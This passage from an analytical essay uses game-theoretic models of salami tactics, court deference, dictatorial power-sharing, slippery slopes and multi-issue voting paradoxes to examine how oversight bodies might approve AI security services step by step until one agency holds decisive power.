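In this example the defender's ability to resist stays the same throughout, but losing a slice often weakens the defender. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models that case. Two states share a territory. Each round, one state, the taker, announces a new division, and the other, the defender, accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory for good, but fighting harms both sides. The taker's chance of winning rises with the amount of land it held before its latest demand, so a defender who fights at once faces the old odds, while one who accepts will face worse odds next time. Both sides know all of this and look ahead.

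Suppose each side starts with half the land, and the taker's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Holding all the land for one year is worth 1, a war reduces the defender's payoff by 1, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. Holding all the land forever is then worth 10, so an even war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the defender.

Now the taker demands an extra 1% of the land. If the defender accepts, it gets 0.49 this year. It can still go to war next year with a 49% chance of winning, which will be worth 4.9 − 1 = 3.9 then, or 3.51 today. Accepting is therefore worth 0.49 + 3.51 = 4, exactly as much as fighting, so the defender has no reason to fight. The same calculation applies to another 1% each year, so after fifty years the defender has nothing left.

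In Fearon's notation, the slice is *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is the defender's cost of war and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next round. The slice grows with the cost of war and shrinks as the defender becomes more patient. If land had no effect on military strength, the taker could demand *c*(1 − *δ*), which is 10% here, and would then stop. A defender that foresees how losing land will weaken it concedes only a tenth as much in each round, but the taker can still cut slices too small to be worth a war.

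In the five-slice example, a defender who looks ahead resists at once because the slices have a fixed size and resistance always works. Fearon's taker chooses the size of each slice and makes it just small enough that the defender won't fight over it. His defender can resist only by going to war, which it may lose. Nobody deceives the defender, but it ends up with nothing because most of the loss lies far in the future and a war would hurt it now.

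Whether the defender ends up conceding all its land depends mainly on how much each piece changes the military odds. Suppose an extra 1% of land improves the taker's odds by only half a percentage point, because defending is relatively easy. With the other numbers unchanged, the slices get smaller and stop when the taker has 70% of the land. The defender loses land faster than it loses strength, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains.

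If an extra 1% of land improves the odds by two points instead, the outcome depends on how much land the taker starts with. In this example, a taker that starts with more than 40% eventually gets all of the land, while one that starts with less has to make concessions until it has almost nothing.

Fearon shows that this contrast between easy defence and easy attack holds for many ways of bargaining, as long as land doesn't pass back and forth and either side can always choose to fight. The fifty-year example is less general, because it relies on the taker making all the offers.

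All these paths are peaceful because the taker can always find a slice small enough for the defender to accept. That fails when a small concession causes a large jump in power. Suppose the border is a river, and whoever crosses it can easily conquer the rest. The taker might sincerely prefer a narrow strip on the far bank to a war, and promise to stop there. But once it held the strip, it would have a strong reason to demand more. The defender knows this, so it may fight rather than give up the strip. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory of this kind.

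A jump can cause a war only if the taker is also dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the current division forever. When power and land are roughly balanced, neither side is dissatisfied, and a jump just freezes the border. Something similar happens when the sides can't divide what they are arguing about into small enough pieces.

### Tripwires, reputation and overreach

Defenders can try to change these calculations before the first slice is taken. A *tripwire* is a small force that can't stop an attack, but whose loss would push its government into responding. The Western garrisons in West Berlin couldn't have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American, British and French soldiers, and their governments could hardly have ignored that. In the earlier example, a government loses 10 by resisting and 4 by accepting a slice. If doing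 nothing after such an attack meant losing another 7 through damaged credibility and public anger, accepting the slice would mean losing 11, so the government would respond even if it expected no further slices.

In slides for NSI (2018), Altman says tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, and cites West Berlin as the precedent. But he warns that deploying tripwire troops can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself. He adds that allied troops may not be enough of a deterrent, and that American troops may not be worth the risk.

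Maass is more doubtful, because slicers usually choose places that don't matter much to the defender. He thinks Spanish Florida is a better guide than West Berlin to today's disputes on Russia's borders and in the seas around China. He would prefer defenders to watch and fortify likely targets, so that quick seizures are difficult, and to prepare punishments short of war. When NATO decided in 2016 to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, he thought they would do more good by strengthening local defences than by serving only as tripwires. This seems right for places that a government wouldn't fight over, because a tripwire only deters an opponent who believes the government would respond.

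Reputation can also make a small loss worth resisting. Suppose three other rivals are watching, and each will take something worth 4 unless the defender resists the first rival. Resisting now loses the defender 10 but saves 16 rather than 4. Fearon suggests reputation as one possible reason why small states sometimes fight great powers that will almost certainly beat them, as Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939. But resisting for this reason works only if the other rivals conclude that the defender would fight them too, and a defender who has lost a lot in one fight may look less able to fight another.

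Slicers also misjudge what opponents will accept. Hitler justified taking Austria and the Sudetenland as bringing Germans into Germany. He couldn't justify occupying Prague in March 1939 that way, and within weeks Britain had promised to help defend Poland. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and expected Britain to accept it, but Britain sent a fleet and retook them. In February 2022, after Maass's article was published, Russia gave up on taking small slices of Ukraine and launched a full invasion. This time Ukraine's army fought, with a large supply of Western weapons.

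A slicer can avoid some of these mistakes by stopping for a few years whenever its rivals become alarmed. But stopping gives rivals time to rearm and delays gains the slicer may be impatient for.

### What carries over to steps that somebody approved?

A reviewer can resist much more easily than Spain could in 1818. If the trade ministry in the opening example had rejected the chip register, it would have lost the register's benefits, but it wouldn't have had to fight anyone. Maass and Fearon explain why opponents let small steps pass mainly by how damaging it would be to resist. A reviewer who could easily refuse and still approves must have some other reason, most obviously that the service looks worth having.

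But a step that one party approves can be a fait accompli for another. The allied governments in that example all have a say in authorizing remote shutdown of data centres, but a country outside the alliance has none, even though the service may be able to shut down its data centres too. That country can protest, impose sanctions, build something similar or attack, all of which are expensive. Fearon's model fits its situation fairly well, since each new service improves the director's odds in any later confrontation. The model fits less well if several outsiders can join forces, because it includes only two states.

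The kind of service also matters, much as the kind of military technology does in Fearon's argument. A world that adopts many purely defensive services, such as secure operating systems, could settle into a balance. Services that find and shut down other people's computers are more like military technology that makes attacking easy. When services complement each other, adding the last one can produce a jump in power, as remote shutdown did in the earlier example of four services. Outsiders have the most reason to resist at that point. A director who wanted to avoid resistance could introduce the last service gradually, one type of chip or one region at a time.

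Late resistance is also more worthwhile when the services are complementary. A defender who waits until the fourth of five equal slices has too little left to save, whereas most of the danger from complementary services arrives at the end, so a late objection can still prevent most of it. But the objector must still be able to resist by then, and a country that has closed its own cyber-defence unit may not be.

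Reviewers and outsiders are both unsure about later steps, even when the director has no hidden plan. Maass points out that salami tactics can be opportunistic. Putin, for example, seems to have been surprised by the revolution that led him to seize Crimea. Similarly, the agency that applies for network monitoring in 2028 may not have thought of the shutdown service it proposes in 2032. If a reviewer asked about its plans, its honest answer wouldn't help the reviewer predict that step.

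Altman's figures are the least applicable to AI deployments because they describe armed seizures of land, often where ownership was unclear, and nobody has comparable data on AI services. Elected leaders who weaken courts and parliaments by lawful means are a closer comparison.

Hungary falls between taking and asking, because a party, a parliament or a court formally approved many of the changes while foreign troops were present. The Communists also took control of the police before they asked for most of the other changes. In the four-service example, the order of approval did not change the director's final chance of stopping a rival, but it could make a large difference to the reviewers. If the shutdown service came first, anyone later reviewing a chip register or a monitoring system would be deciding on an application from an agency that could already turn off their computers.

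## Why would a cautious reviewer approve every step?

A reviewer that can reject an AI service without risking a war might still approve one service after another and regret the result. This can happen to a careful reviewer as well as a careless one. A careful reviewer can read every application, foresee what the approvals will add up to, and dislike that outcome, yet still do better by its own standards by approving the next service than by refusing it.

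### A court that wants to keep its options open

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020), in *Executive Absolutism*, show how this can happen in a game between a politician and a court. The politician, usually a president, wants as much authority as she can get over some area of policy, such as immigration or trade. Her authority can be anything from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and she starts with none. Every round follows the same order:

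1. Circumstances change. There may be a war, a slump or nothing much, and both sides can see which.
2. The politician claims some level of authority.
3. The court upholds or overturns the claim.
4. If the court upholds it, she has that authority for good. If the court overturns it, she keeps what she had before and can never get more.

In ordinary times, the court wants the politician to have a limited level of authority, *κ*. Circumstances shift this ideal by *θ*, which is positive in an emergency and negative when times are unusually unfavourable to her claims. The court's loss in each round is the square of the gap between her authority and *κ* + *θ*, so it barely minds small departures but strongly dislikes large ones. It also cares about future rounds, and gives each round *β* times the weight of the one before.

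In every equilibrium of the game (every pair of strategies in which each side is doing its best against the other), the politician's authority grows until it is complete, even though the court can permanently end the expansion at any moment.

In quiet times, the politician might ask for slightly more authority than she has. If the court upholds the claim, it suffers a slight loss. If it overturns the claim, it can never give her more authority, even in a catastrophe when it would badly want to. The first loss shrinks towards zero as the claim gets smaller, but the second doesn't, so the court will always uphold a small enough claim. The politician knows this and never asks for so much that the court would refuse.

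The court still slows her down. It would strike down a claim to complete authority in any round when circumstances weren't bad enough to justify it. If she already has authority *a*, the court upholds such a claim only when

*θ* ≥ ((1 + *a*)/2 − *κ*) / (1 − *β*).

The fraction (1 + *a*)/2 is the midpoint between her current authority and complete authority. If only the present round mattered, the court would prefer complete authority whenever its ideal was above that midpoint. But the grant is permanent, so this round's emergency has to outweigh all the later rounds in which she will have more authority than the court wants. Dividing by 1 − *β* accounts for those later rounds.

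The formula also implies that the emergencies have to be severe. With *κ* at 0.2 and *β* at 0.9, the court upholds a first claim to complete authority only if *θ* is at least 3, which puts the court's ideal level of authority at 3.2 or more on a scale that stops at 1. (An ideal above 1 means the emergency is so urgent that even complete authority seems too little.) If the politician already has nearly complete authority, *θ* must be about 8. Howell and colleagues assume that *θ* can exceed 1/(1 − *β*), which is 10 here. Such emergencies can be extremely rare in their model, but they must be possible.

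### How fast would the powers grow?

A simplified version with invented numbers gives a sense of the speed. A security agency can hold up to 100 points of power, and a regulator decides on its requests. In a calm year, each point the agency holds lowers the regulator's payoff by 1, because of lost privacy and the risk of abuse. An AI disaster happens in one year out of a hundred on average, and in that year each point raises the payoff by 49. The regulator gives each year 90% as much weight as the year before. Approvals are permanent, and a single refusal freezes the agency's powers for good.

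Each approved point lowers the regulator's payoff by an average of 0.5 a year, counting both calm and disastrous years. If the regulator approves a point in a calm year, it loses 1 now and 4.5 later, or 5.5 in all, so it would never approve one then for its own sake. If it approves a point in a disaster, it gains 49 now and loses 4.5 later, a net gain of 44.5. The regulator therefore wants to be able to approve points if a disaster comes next year. For each point it hasn't yet approved, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 44.5, or about 0.4, today.

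In the first year without a disaster, the agency asks for 6.8 points. The regulator loses about 37 by granting them, but keeping the other 93.2 available is worth the same amount to it, so it approves. The next year, the agency asks for the same share of what is left. After ten such years the agency holds half of all the powers, and after thirty it holds 88%.

The regulator gains little from its flexibility. In each year without a disaster, the agency asks for just enough to make approval no better for the regulator than refusal, so the regulator benefits only if a disaster strikes before the next request.

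Changing the rules of the example shows which of them matter.

| Version of the example | Agency's powers after ten calm years | Its powers in a calm year after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50% | 100% |
| Each point costs the regulator 2 in a calm year, not 1 | 19% | 100% |
| Each point is worth only 5 in a disaster | 0% | 0% |
| A refused agency can ask again next year | 0% | 100% |
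| Approvals lapse after a year, but a refusal is still final | 45% | 45% |
| Approvals lapse after a year, and a refused agency can ask again | 0% | 0% |

A regulator that dislikes the agency's powers twice as much still grants them, but more slowly. If the agency can ask again after a refusal, the regulator loses nothing by refusing every request in calm years. The agency then has no powers until the first disaster, when it gets all of them. There is an even chance that the first disaster happens within 69 years.

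If a refusal is final, expiry dates help less than one might expect. The regulator renews 45 points every year because refusing would end its chance to grant emergency powers later. The regulator wants to grant full powers during a disaster and none at other times, and only the last version achieves this.

### What would break the result?

Howell and colleagues try a milder rule, under which overturning a claim rules out only authority beyond the level the politician claimed. The court still upholds some new claim in all circumstances. Refusing even a small increase still rules out everything above it, which helps explain this result. They can't prove that the politician always ends up with complete authority, since she might deliberately provoke a refusal to settle sooner at a lower limit. But she does get it if she is sufficiently patient or impatient.

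They also consider a court that sets the level of authority itself instead of responding to claims. The court would pause the growth of authority in unfavourable times, much like the regulator whose agency can ask again. Authority would still eventually become complete, because the court would grant it in some emergency and couldn't take it back. The politician's freedom to make claims speeds up the process, but complete authority is inevitable because grants are permanent and some emergencies are severe enough to justify them.

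Courts sometimes reverse themselves, especially after new judges arrive, although Howell and colleagues think American courts hardly ever withdraw authority they have approved for a president. A court could also limit a wartime ruling to wartime. If every ruling applied only to the exact circumstances of its case, no authority would accumulate. Howell and colleagues conjecture that if a ruling applied to a whole category of circumstances, such as all wars, a politician would gradually get as much authority as possible within each category.

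With milder emergencies, the politician in the model is no longer certain to gain complete authority. She can still gain some, but once she passes a certain level, the court has less need for flexibility and would refuse a claim to all of it. She may later get more by waiting for a good moment, so complete authority remains possible. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) call the accumulation "often persistent" in the journal version's abstract, having called it simply persistent in the 2020 abstract.

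The politician herself might also want less than complete authority, but Howell and colleagues don't expect such restraint from American presidents. Or she might fear what an opponent would do with her powers. When two rivals take turns in office in their model, authority still becomes complete unless the incumbent is likely enough to lose. A leader who expects to leave office soon, and to stay out for a while, has a reason to establish limits before she goes.

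The model leaves out legislatures, parties and an angry public in order to show what a court could do alone, so we can't use it to estimate how likely complete authority is in a real country. But it does refute the common reassurance that an honest and far-sighted reviewer with a veto is enough.

### A reviewer who fears the threat and the director

A regulator of AI defences is in much the same position as the court if it fears both an attack by uncontrolled AI and the agency that would stop one. The more dangerous it thinks uncontrolled AI could be, the more it will concede to the agency in calm years to keep strong defences available. Uncertainty has a similar effect. Howell and colleagues find that a wider spread of possible circumstances, with the average unchanged, makes the court at least as lenient and often more so. If fast AI progress makes the next decade harder to predict, it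 gives the agency a better argument even in years when nothing goes wrong.

A ministry that rejects a chip register in 2030 can normally approve one in 2031. But when a defence has to be in place before the threat, as Drexler wanted, a delay can have some of the effect of a permanent refusal. Although a court can grant authority overnight, engineers need time to build a shutdown service, and governments may need years to agree on one. If building it takes three years, a regulator that refuses this year won't have it in a disaster next year, even if it is willing to approve it by then.

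Approvals may also be less permanent than in the model, at least legally, because a parliament can repeal a law. But as with the power company that lost its security staff, repeal is practical only if somebody has maintained an alternative.

The weakest assumption for AI seems to be that the regulator would want the director to have complete powers in a bad enough emergency. Unlike a president with complete authority over immigration, who can still lose an election, a director with decisive power can't be removed. A regulator might consider that as bad as the disaster those powers are meant to prevent. It would then be like the regulator in the numerical example that values each point at only 5 in a disaster. It would refuse complete powers even in an emergency, so it would gain nothing by keeping them available.

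A regulator like that could still approve a lot before it reached its limit, and it would need to know where the limit was. This is hard when the services are complementary, because they add most of their power at the end, whereas in the example every point is equally bad for the regulator. A regulator that understood this would be lenient with the early services and strict with the late ones, but that makes sense only if it can tell them apart.

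Staff changes at the regulator can also matter. Howell and colleagues find that a judge becomes stricter if she expects a more permissive successor, because any authority she grants now will grow faster after she leaves. She becomes more lenient if she expects a stricter successor. The same reasoning could lead the head of an AI regulator to approve a doubtful service in her last year because she trusts her successor to refuse the next one.

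They also find that a politician the court restrained earlier can end up with more authority than one it indulged. A court becomes less tolerant of further claims as a politician's authority grows, so in an emergency the politician with less may be able to claim everything when the other can't. A regulator that has been strict may therefore concede the most when an accident frightens it.

### When the reviewer can't see what the director does

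The court in this game knows exactly how much authority the politician has, but reviewers of AI services may not. An agency with permission to look for intrusions might start using the same data to follow journalists, and the parliament that approved the monitoring might hear only rumours.

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator who shares power with allies. He can use his position to gain power at their expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains that he succeeds because both the allies have imperfect information about what he is doing and he can't make a binding promise to stop. In what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler. If he gets away with enough power grabs, he may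 reach an established dictatorship, where the threat is no longer credible.

Invented numbers can illustrate why the allies might wait too long. Say they think there is a 30% chance that the ruler is grabbing power, then notice a warning sign, such as an unexplained change of command in the palace guard. Signs like this appear 60% of the time when he is grabbing power and 20% of the time when he isn't, so the allies should now put the chance at 56%. Attempting a coup does them 4 units of harm, and a successful coup spares them 20 units if he is grabbing power.

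With a 50% chance of success, a coup saves the allies 5.6 on average, so they should attempt it. But if earlier power grabs have cut their chance to 30%, a coup saves only 3.4, and they should do nothing. At 20%, they have no reason to attempt one even if they are certain of the ruler's guilt. The ruler only has to get through the period when the allies are strong enough to act but not yet sure enough of his guilt.

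Better information would help them. Suppose the warning sign appeared 90% of the time when he was grabbing power and only 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing it would raise their estimate of the chance that he was grabbing power to 79%. A coup with a 30% chance of success would then be worthwhile.

For AI services, the allies might be the governments that jointly authorized a shutdown service, and their equivalent of a coup might be withdrawing from the arrangement. They would want to know about unauthorized uses early, while withdrawing can still restrain the director. If an audit uncovers the abuse five years later, they may be unable to do anything about it.

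A dictator's allies also have to use or threaten violence to restrain him, whereas a regulator can often impose a fine. Svolik's model therefore fits a security agency with its own armed force better than a company in a country with working courts. Howell and colleagues also point out that Svolik's dictator gains power in jumps of a fixed size, so the model is little help in explaining how a director would choose the size of each step.

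### How one approval changes the next decision

So far we have assumed that the same reviewer, with the same preferences, faces every step. In practice, an approval can change who makes the next decision, what they want and how much the next step costs. Volokh, a law professor, examines these possibilities in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it substantially more likely that other people will choose B, which you oppose. B doesn't have to be a bigger version of A or follow logically from it.

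His running example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. Once guns are registered, the government knows which houses to visit, so confiscation becomes easier. Registration might also discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Supporters of gun control would gain momentum from winning. Some people might come to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the government. Others might ignore each new rule because it seems too small to bother with.

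Much of this also applies to the chip register. A register that records where the chips are makes it cheaper to build a service that switches them off. If registration drives small operators out of business, fewer companies will lobby against the next restriction. The lower cost is probably the more important effect, because a legislature that would have rejected a shutdown service at its original price might accept it at a tenth of that price without changing its views about privacy and state power.

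Approvals can also create new interest groups. Volokh imagines that Congress legalizes the sale of marijuana but still bans marijuana advertising. A large legal industry would then come into the open, and it might use its employees, campaign money and friendly legislators from the states that grow the crop to get the advertising ban lifted. A company that runs a monitoring service for the government would have similar resources and a similar reason to lobby for a wider contract.

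If people easily evade a rule, its supporters can also present an extension as a way to close the loophole. Suppose the register covers only the most powerful chips, and developers respond by linking thousands of weaker ones. The ministry could then ask to register those as well. Someone who opposed registering every chip in the country might find it awkward to object, since the alternative is to keep a register that doesn't work.

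Volokh also explains why legislators pay little attention to small extensions. Studying a proposal takes time, and if little seems to be at stake, they do better to spend that time elsewhere and defer to people they usually agree with. A legislator with a budget crisis and a school reform to deal with has even more reason to do this. Legislators may also trade away small points to win larger ones, or keep quiet because they don't want colleagues to think them extreme.

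Precedent can have the same effect on judges. Volokh suggests that a judge who finds four similar earlier rulings may quickly accept the rule they seem to share, but will look harder at a ruling that differs greatly from the others. A regulator might treat previous approvals the same way. The fifth small extension looks normal because the first four were small, even though their combined effect could be what most needs attention.

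Small changes can still fail. Volokh notes that people may defer to experts who oppose a change as easily as to experts who support it. If the opponents don't mind looking stubborn and the supporters do, the change is easier to block. Small steps have an advantage mainly when respected institutions or very committed groups support them. AI defences may well have both kinds of support, since the agencies that ask for them tend to know more about the threat than legislators do.

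### Refusing a good first step

A reviewer who understands all this can refuse the first step. Suppose a chip register would benefit a ministry by 5, and a combined system under one agency would harm it by 30. The ministry thinks the combined system has a 10% chance of coming about without the register and a 30% chance with it. The register then adds an expected harm of 6, which exceeds its benefit of 5, so the ministry should refuse it, even though it likes the register and expects nothing terrible to follow.

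Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model in 2012 in which this kind of foresight prevents change. The people in charge choose a policy and who will be in charge next. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarize it, they may reject a constitution that would give them better policies if they expect it to lead eventually to a constitution they like less.

An earlier model by the same three economists, from 2008, illustrates the logic with a simple example. Three people with power 3, 4 and 5 share a pie in proportion to their power, and any group can throw out the rest if its combined power is greater. The people with 3 and 4 could together throw out the person with 5. That would raise the weakest person's share from 25% to 43%, but the person with 4 would then throw her out. She therefore refuses to join, and all three stay.

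If a fourth person with power 10 joins, the other three can combine their power of 12 to throw him out. They do this even though he is the most powerful, because they can foresee that they couldn't trust him in a group with only two of them, where he would be stronger than both together. The three can trust each other afterwards because none of them could safely remove another.

Directors of AI services might reason the same way. A medium-sized power could refuse to help the strongest director disable a rival, even a dangerous one, if it expected to be next. Such refusals are a real obstacle to decisive power, and they depend on foresight rather than goodwill. But the same foresight can lead directors to block a register or joint monitoring system that would have made everyone better off.

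Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency, and discusses constitutional rights as a way to prevent it. A legal limit on later steps can make the first step easier to approve. In the ministry's case, a reliable guarantee that no single agency could control both the register and a shutdown service might cut the added risk from 20 percentage points to 10. The expected harm would then fall from 6 to 3, and the ministry could approve the register.

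Someone who refuses every first step would have to give up a lot. Volokh notes that people accept police departments, even though some police forces have ended up serving a police state. Refusal is also risky, he says, because blocking a first step might provoke a backlash that brings about the feared outcome. If a ministry rejected the chip register and an accident followed, a frightened parliament might, in the same week, approve the register, the shutdown service and a single agency to run both.

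### Do reviewers notice the total?

Another, simpler possibility is that people don't notice slow change. The usual illustration is the frog that supposedly jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water while somebody heats it. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, from the Volokh Conspiracy blog's serialization of Volokh's article, opens with this parable and its usual application to liberty.

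Unlike the frog, most of the reviewers considered so far can notice the change. The court in *Executive Absolutism* sees every increase and knows where the series will end. Volokh's busy legislator could add up the extensions but has other priorities. All three let every step through, but they need different help. A yearly summary of the director's total powers could help a reviewer who hadn't noticed the change, and it would save the legislator some work. It wouldn't help the court, which already has the information and approves anyway.

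This makes approval records hard to interpret. In the baseline game, the court never overturns a claim, because the politician only makes claims that it will uphold. The court's willingness to refuse limits every claim she makes, but an observer who saw a 100% approval rate might conclude that the court wasn't scrutinizing the claims.

Approval rates for AI agents have the same ambiguity. Many agents ask their users for permission before they do something risky, such as deleting a file or running a command. Suppose the user ought to refuse 1% of an agent's requests. A user who judges every request correctly will approve 99% of them. That is almost the same rate as for a user who approves everything without reading it, and who therefore provides no protection.

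A change in the approval rate as users gain experience would also be ambiguous, because someone who approves more requests after six months may have stopped reading them or may have learned which kinds are safe. A better test would be to include some requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve. To find out whether gradual change matters, a researcher could ask one group for a sequence of slowly widening permissions and another for the widest permission at once, then compare how many people in each group accept the widest one.

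We could learn only a little about legislatures and regulators from even a good experiment of that kind. A user may face dozens of requests in an afternoon, alone, while trying to finish something else. A regulator may decide on a few large applications a year, with specialist staff and a legal duty to give reasons. Companies that would lose from an approval also have a motive to pay lawyers to find faults in the application. On the other hand, the user usually asked for the task and will suffer if it goes wrong, while a regulator may approve a service whose worst effects fall on people in another country. The user can also often undo a mistake the same day.

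A user's approval rate also measures responses to single requests. A user might approve a hundred requests and then be horrified by a list of everything the agent could now do, or might be content with it. The approval rate would not show either reaction, and the same is true of a parliament's voting record.

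## Can every step win a vote when nobody wants the result?

Parliaments, alliances and other groups will decide on many AI services. A group can approve every service on a list even though none of its members wants the whole list. For example, if three allied governments vote by majority on three services, and each government wants a different two, every service passes with two votes.

| | Network monitoring | Chip register | Remote shutdown |
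|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

All three services pass, but no government voted for all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named this pattern in *The paradox of multiple elections*. A working version of the paper gives the example of elections for president, senator and representative, where the winning combination of parties may be one that no voter chose.

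In the three-voter case, the winning package got no votes, but neither did four others. Brams and colleagues give a second example, with 13 voters, in which the winner is the only package with no votes. Here is their full tally, with services in place of offices.

| Services the voter wants | Voters |
|---|---|
| All three | 0 |
| Monitoring and register | 3 |
| Monitoring and shutdown | 3 |
| Register and shutdown | 3 |
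| Monitoring only | 1 |
| Register only | 1 |
| Shutdown only | 1 |
| None | 1 |

Each service passes 7–6 because six voters want it along with one other service and one voter wants it alone.

### Real ballots

In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Eleven of them won a majority in Los Angeles County. Brams and colleagues looked at the ballots of about 1.8 million voters there and found that nobody had voted for the winning side on all 28. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so more than 99% of the combinations were bound to get no votes.

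Three environmental bond proposals on the same ballot are more informative, because they allow only eight combinations of votes. County voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, while 26% voted for all three and 25% voted against all three.

The same thing can happen in a legislature with just two bills. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement in November, but only 18% of members voted for both. The budget passed with Democratic votes alone, while 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supported the trade agreement. A director could likewise win approval for a register from one coalition and for a shutdown service from another.

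### Unchosen or unwanted?

Brams and colleagues stress that a package can get no votes without being anyone's least favourite. The House figures don't show whether members disliked having both laws. Similarly, each government in the three-service example got its way on two of the three votes, and might be fairly happy with the result.

Whether the governments would rather have all three services or none depends on how much each one minds the service it opposed. Suppose each of the two services a government wants is worth 1 to it. If the unwanted service is worth −1, having all three is worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is better than having none. If the unwanted service is worth −3, the governments still vote the same way, but having all three is worth −1 to each of them, and they would all rather have none.

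These governments have *separable* preferences, meaning that each wants or opposes a given service regardless of what happens to the other services. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that separability isn't enough to prevent a result that is worse for everybody than some alternative. With three or more proposals, such a result is possible under any rule that treats voters alike and decides every proposal separately by the same method.

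Any such rule sometimes produces a package of decisions that nobody voted for in full. Every voter then disagrees with at least one part of it, and each might care about that part so much that they would prefer the opposite decision on every proposal. Majority voting avoids the problem if there are only two proposals and an odd number of voters, or if every voter cares equally about every proposal.

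Governments seem unlikely to care equally about every AI service. A country with a large chip industry may care far more about the register than about network monitoring. Separability is doubtful too, because a government might accept a register on its own but oppose one that guides a shutdown service.

### Does it help to vote on one service at a time?

Now suppose each government still has a favourite pair of services and would accept any two, but ranks having all three last because it fears the combination. If the governments hold all three votes at once, each may vote for its favourite pair, and all three services then pass. In *Combinatorial Voting*, Ahn and Oliveros (2010) call this kind of difficulty a political exposure problem. A voter's best choice on one issue depends on the results of the others, which she doesn't yet know.

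Voting in sequence solves this problem. If monitoring and the register have already passed, the last vote is a choice between two services and three, and all three governments reject the third service. In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) find that sequential voting and vote trading each prevent a group from choosing a package that everyone ranks last. They add that both are easier in legislatures than in referendums.

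This works only if the governments know what has already passed and the same governments decide throughout. The order of the proposals also affects what they approve. If shutdown comes last, they reject it, but if it comes first, they may approve it and later reject the register instead. A director who cares most about shutdown would therefore propose it early.

Voting in sequence doesn't help governments that each strongly oppose a different service. In the earlier case, each wanted service is worth 1 and the unwanted one is worth −3. When shutdown comes up last, A and B want it, whatever has passed before, and outvote C. Everyone can foresee this, and can also foresee that B and C will pass the register and that A and C will pass monitoring. All three services pass, although each government knew from the start that it would rather have none.

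A and B could avoid this result by agreeing to vote down both monitoring and the register, leaving only the shutdown service, which both want. Each would then get 1 instead of −1. But C could offer either of them a different deal, and A or B might break the agreement once the other had kept its side.

### Ten services and 1,024 packages

In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied how bad the result could get when voters are perfectly rational and know everyone's preferences. Such voters may vote against something they want. In one example, three neighbours vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. One wants both but votes against the pool because she can see that the others would respond to a pool by rejecting the court, which she wants more.

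With ten yes-or-no issues, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible packages. Xia and colleagues prove that for any group of at least 201 voters, there are preferences that lead these far-sighted voters to a package that every one of them ranks among the seven worst. At most 55 packages are worse than this outcome in even one voter's opinion. Subtracting 55 from 1,024 gives 969, the number in their theorem of packages that everyone prefers to the outcome. (That count appears to include the outcome itself, so the number should probably be 968.)

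Rational voters can end up there because, at each vote, they compare only the package they expect if the service passes with the one they expect if it fails. Each majority approves because it correctly expects refusal to lead to something it likes even less. The eventual winner therefore has to beat only ten rivals, one at each vote, and a different majority can prefer it each time. Voters never get to choose between it and hundreds of better packages, because reaching those would require later votes to go differently, and nobody can promise how a future majority will vote.

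The same reasoning shows why the outcome can't be everybody's last choice. With 201 voters, at least 101 must prefer the winner in each of the ten comparisons. That makes at least 1,010 preferences in its favour, or slightly more than five per voter. At least one voter must therefore prefer it to six or more of its rivals, which puts it seventh from the bottom or higher in that voter's ranking.

Xia and colleagues constructed this worst case to find out how weak the guarantee is. It doesn't show how often real groups get a similar result, and a parliament whose members broadly agree about AI defences may never come close. But it rules out the idea that informed, far-sighted voters will always avoid a package they all dislike.

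Preferences with more structure give better guarantees. If they are separable, far-sighted voters get the same result as voters who vote for what they want on each decision. Since each decision has majority support, at least one voter agrees with at least five of the ten. Reversing one or more of those five would make the package worse for that voter, and there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to do so. That voter therefore ranks the outcome at least 32nd from the bottom. The guarantee is still weak, since everyone may rank the outcome among the worst 64.

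The guarantee is much stronger if every voter cares more about each decision than about all the later ones together. At least one voter then ranks the outcome in the top quarter, and at least half of the voters rank it in the top half. A group could try to meet this condition by deciding the most important issues first. But complementary services add most of their power when the last ones are approved, whatever the order, so there may be no order that meets the condition.

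Changing the order of the votes doesn't reliably prevent this either. Xia and colleagues show that some sets of preferences lead to the same terrible package in every possible order. With ten issues and at least 182 voters, there are other preferences that would let whoever sets the order obtain any of the 1,024 possible packages.

### A director who chooses the next proposal

So far, the list of services has been fixed. A director who can adapt each proposal to what has just passed may have even more influence. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals to a group that votes by majority. The voters look ahead, and she can't commit in advance to later proposals.

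The paper's opening example has four policies, which we can read as a security agency's current powers and three possible systems, called narrow, partial and full. Three legislators, Ada, Ben and Cara, must settle the agency's powers for next year, and the agency has time for three proposals.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Full | Partial | Narrow | Current |
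| Ada | Current | Full | Partial | Narrow |
| Ben | Partial | Narrow | Current | Full |
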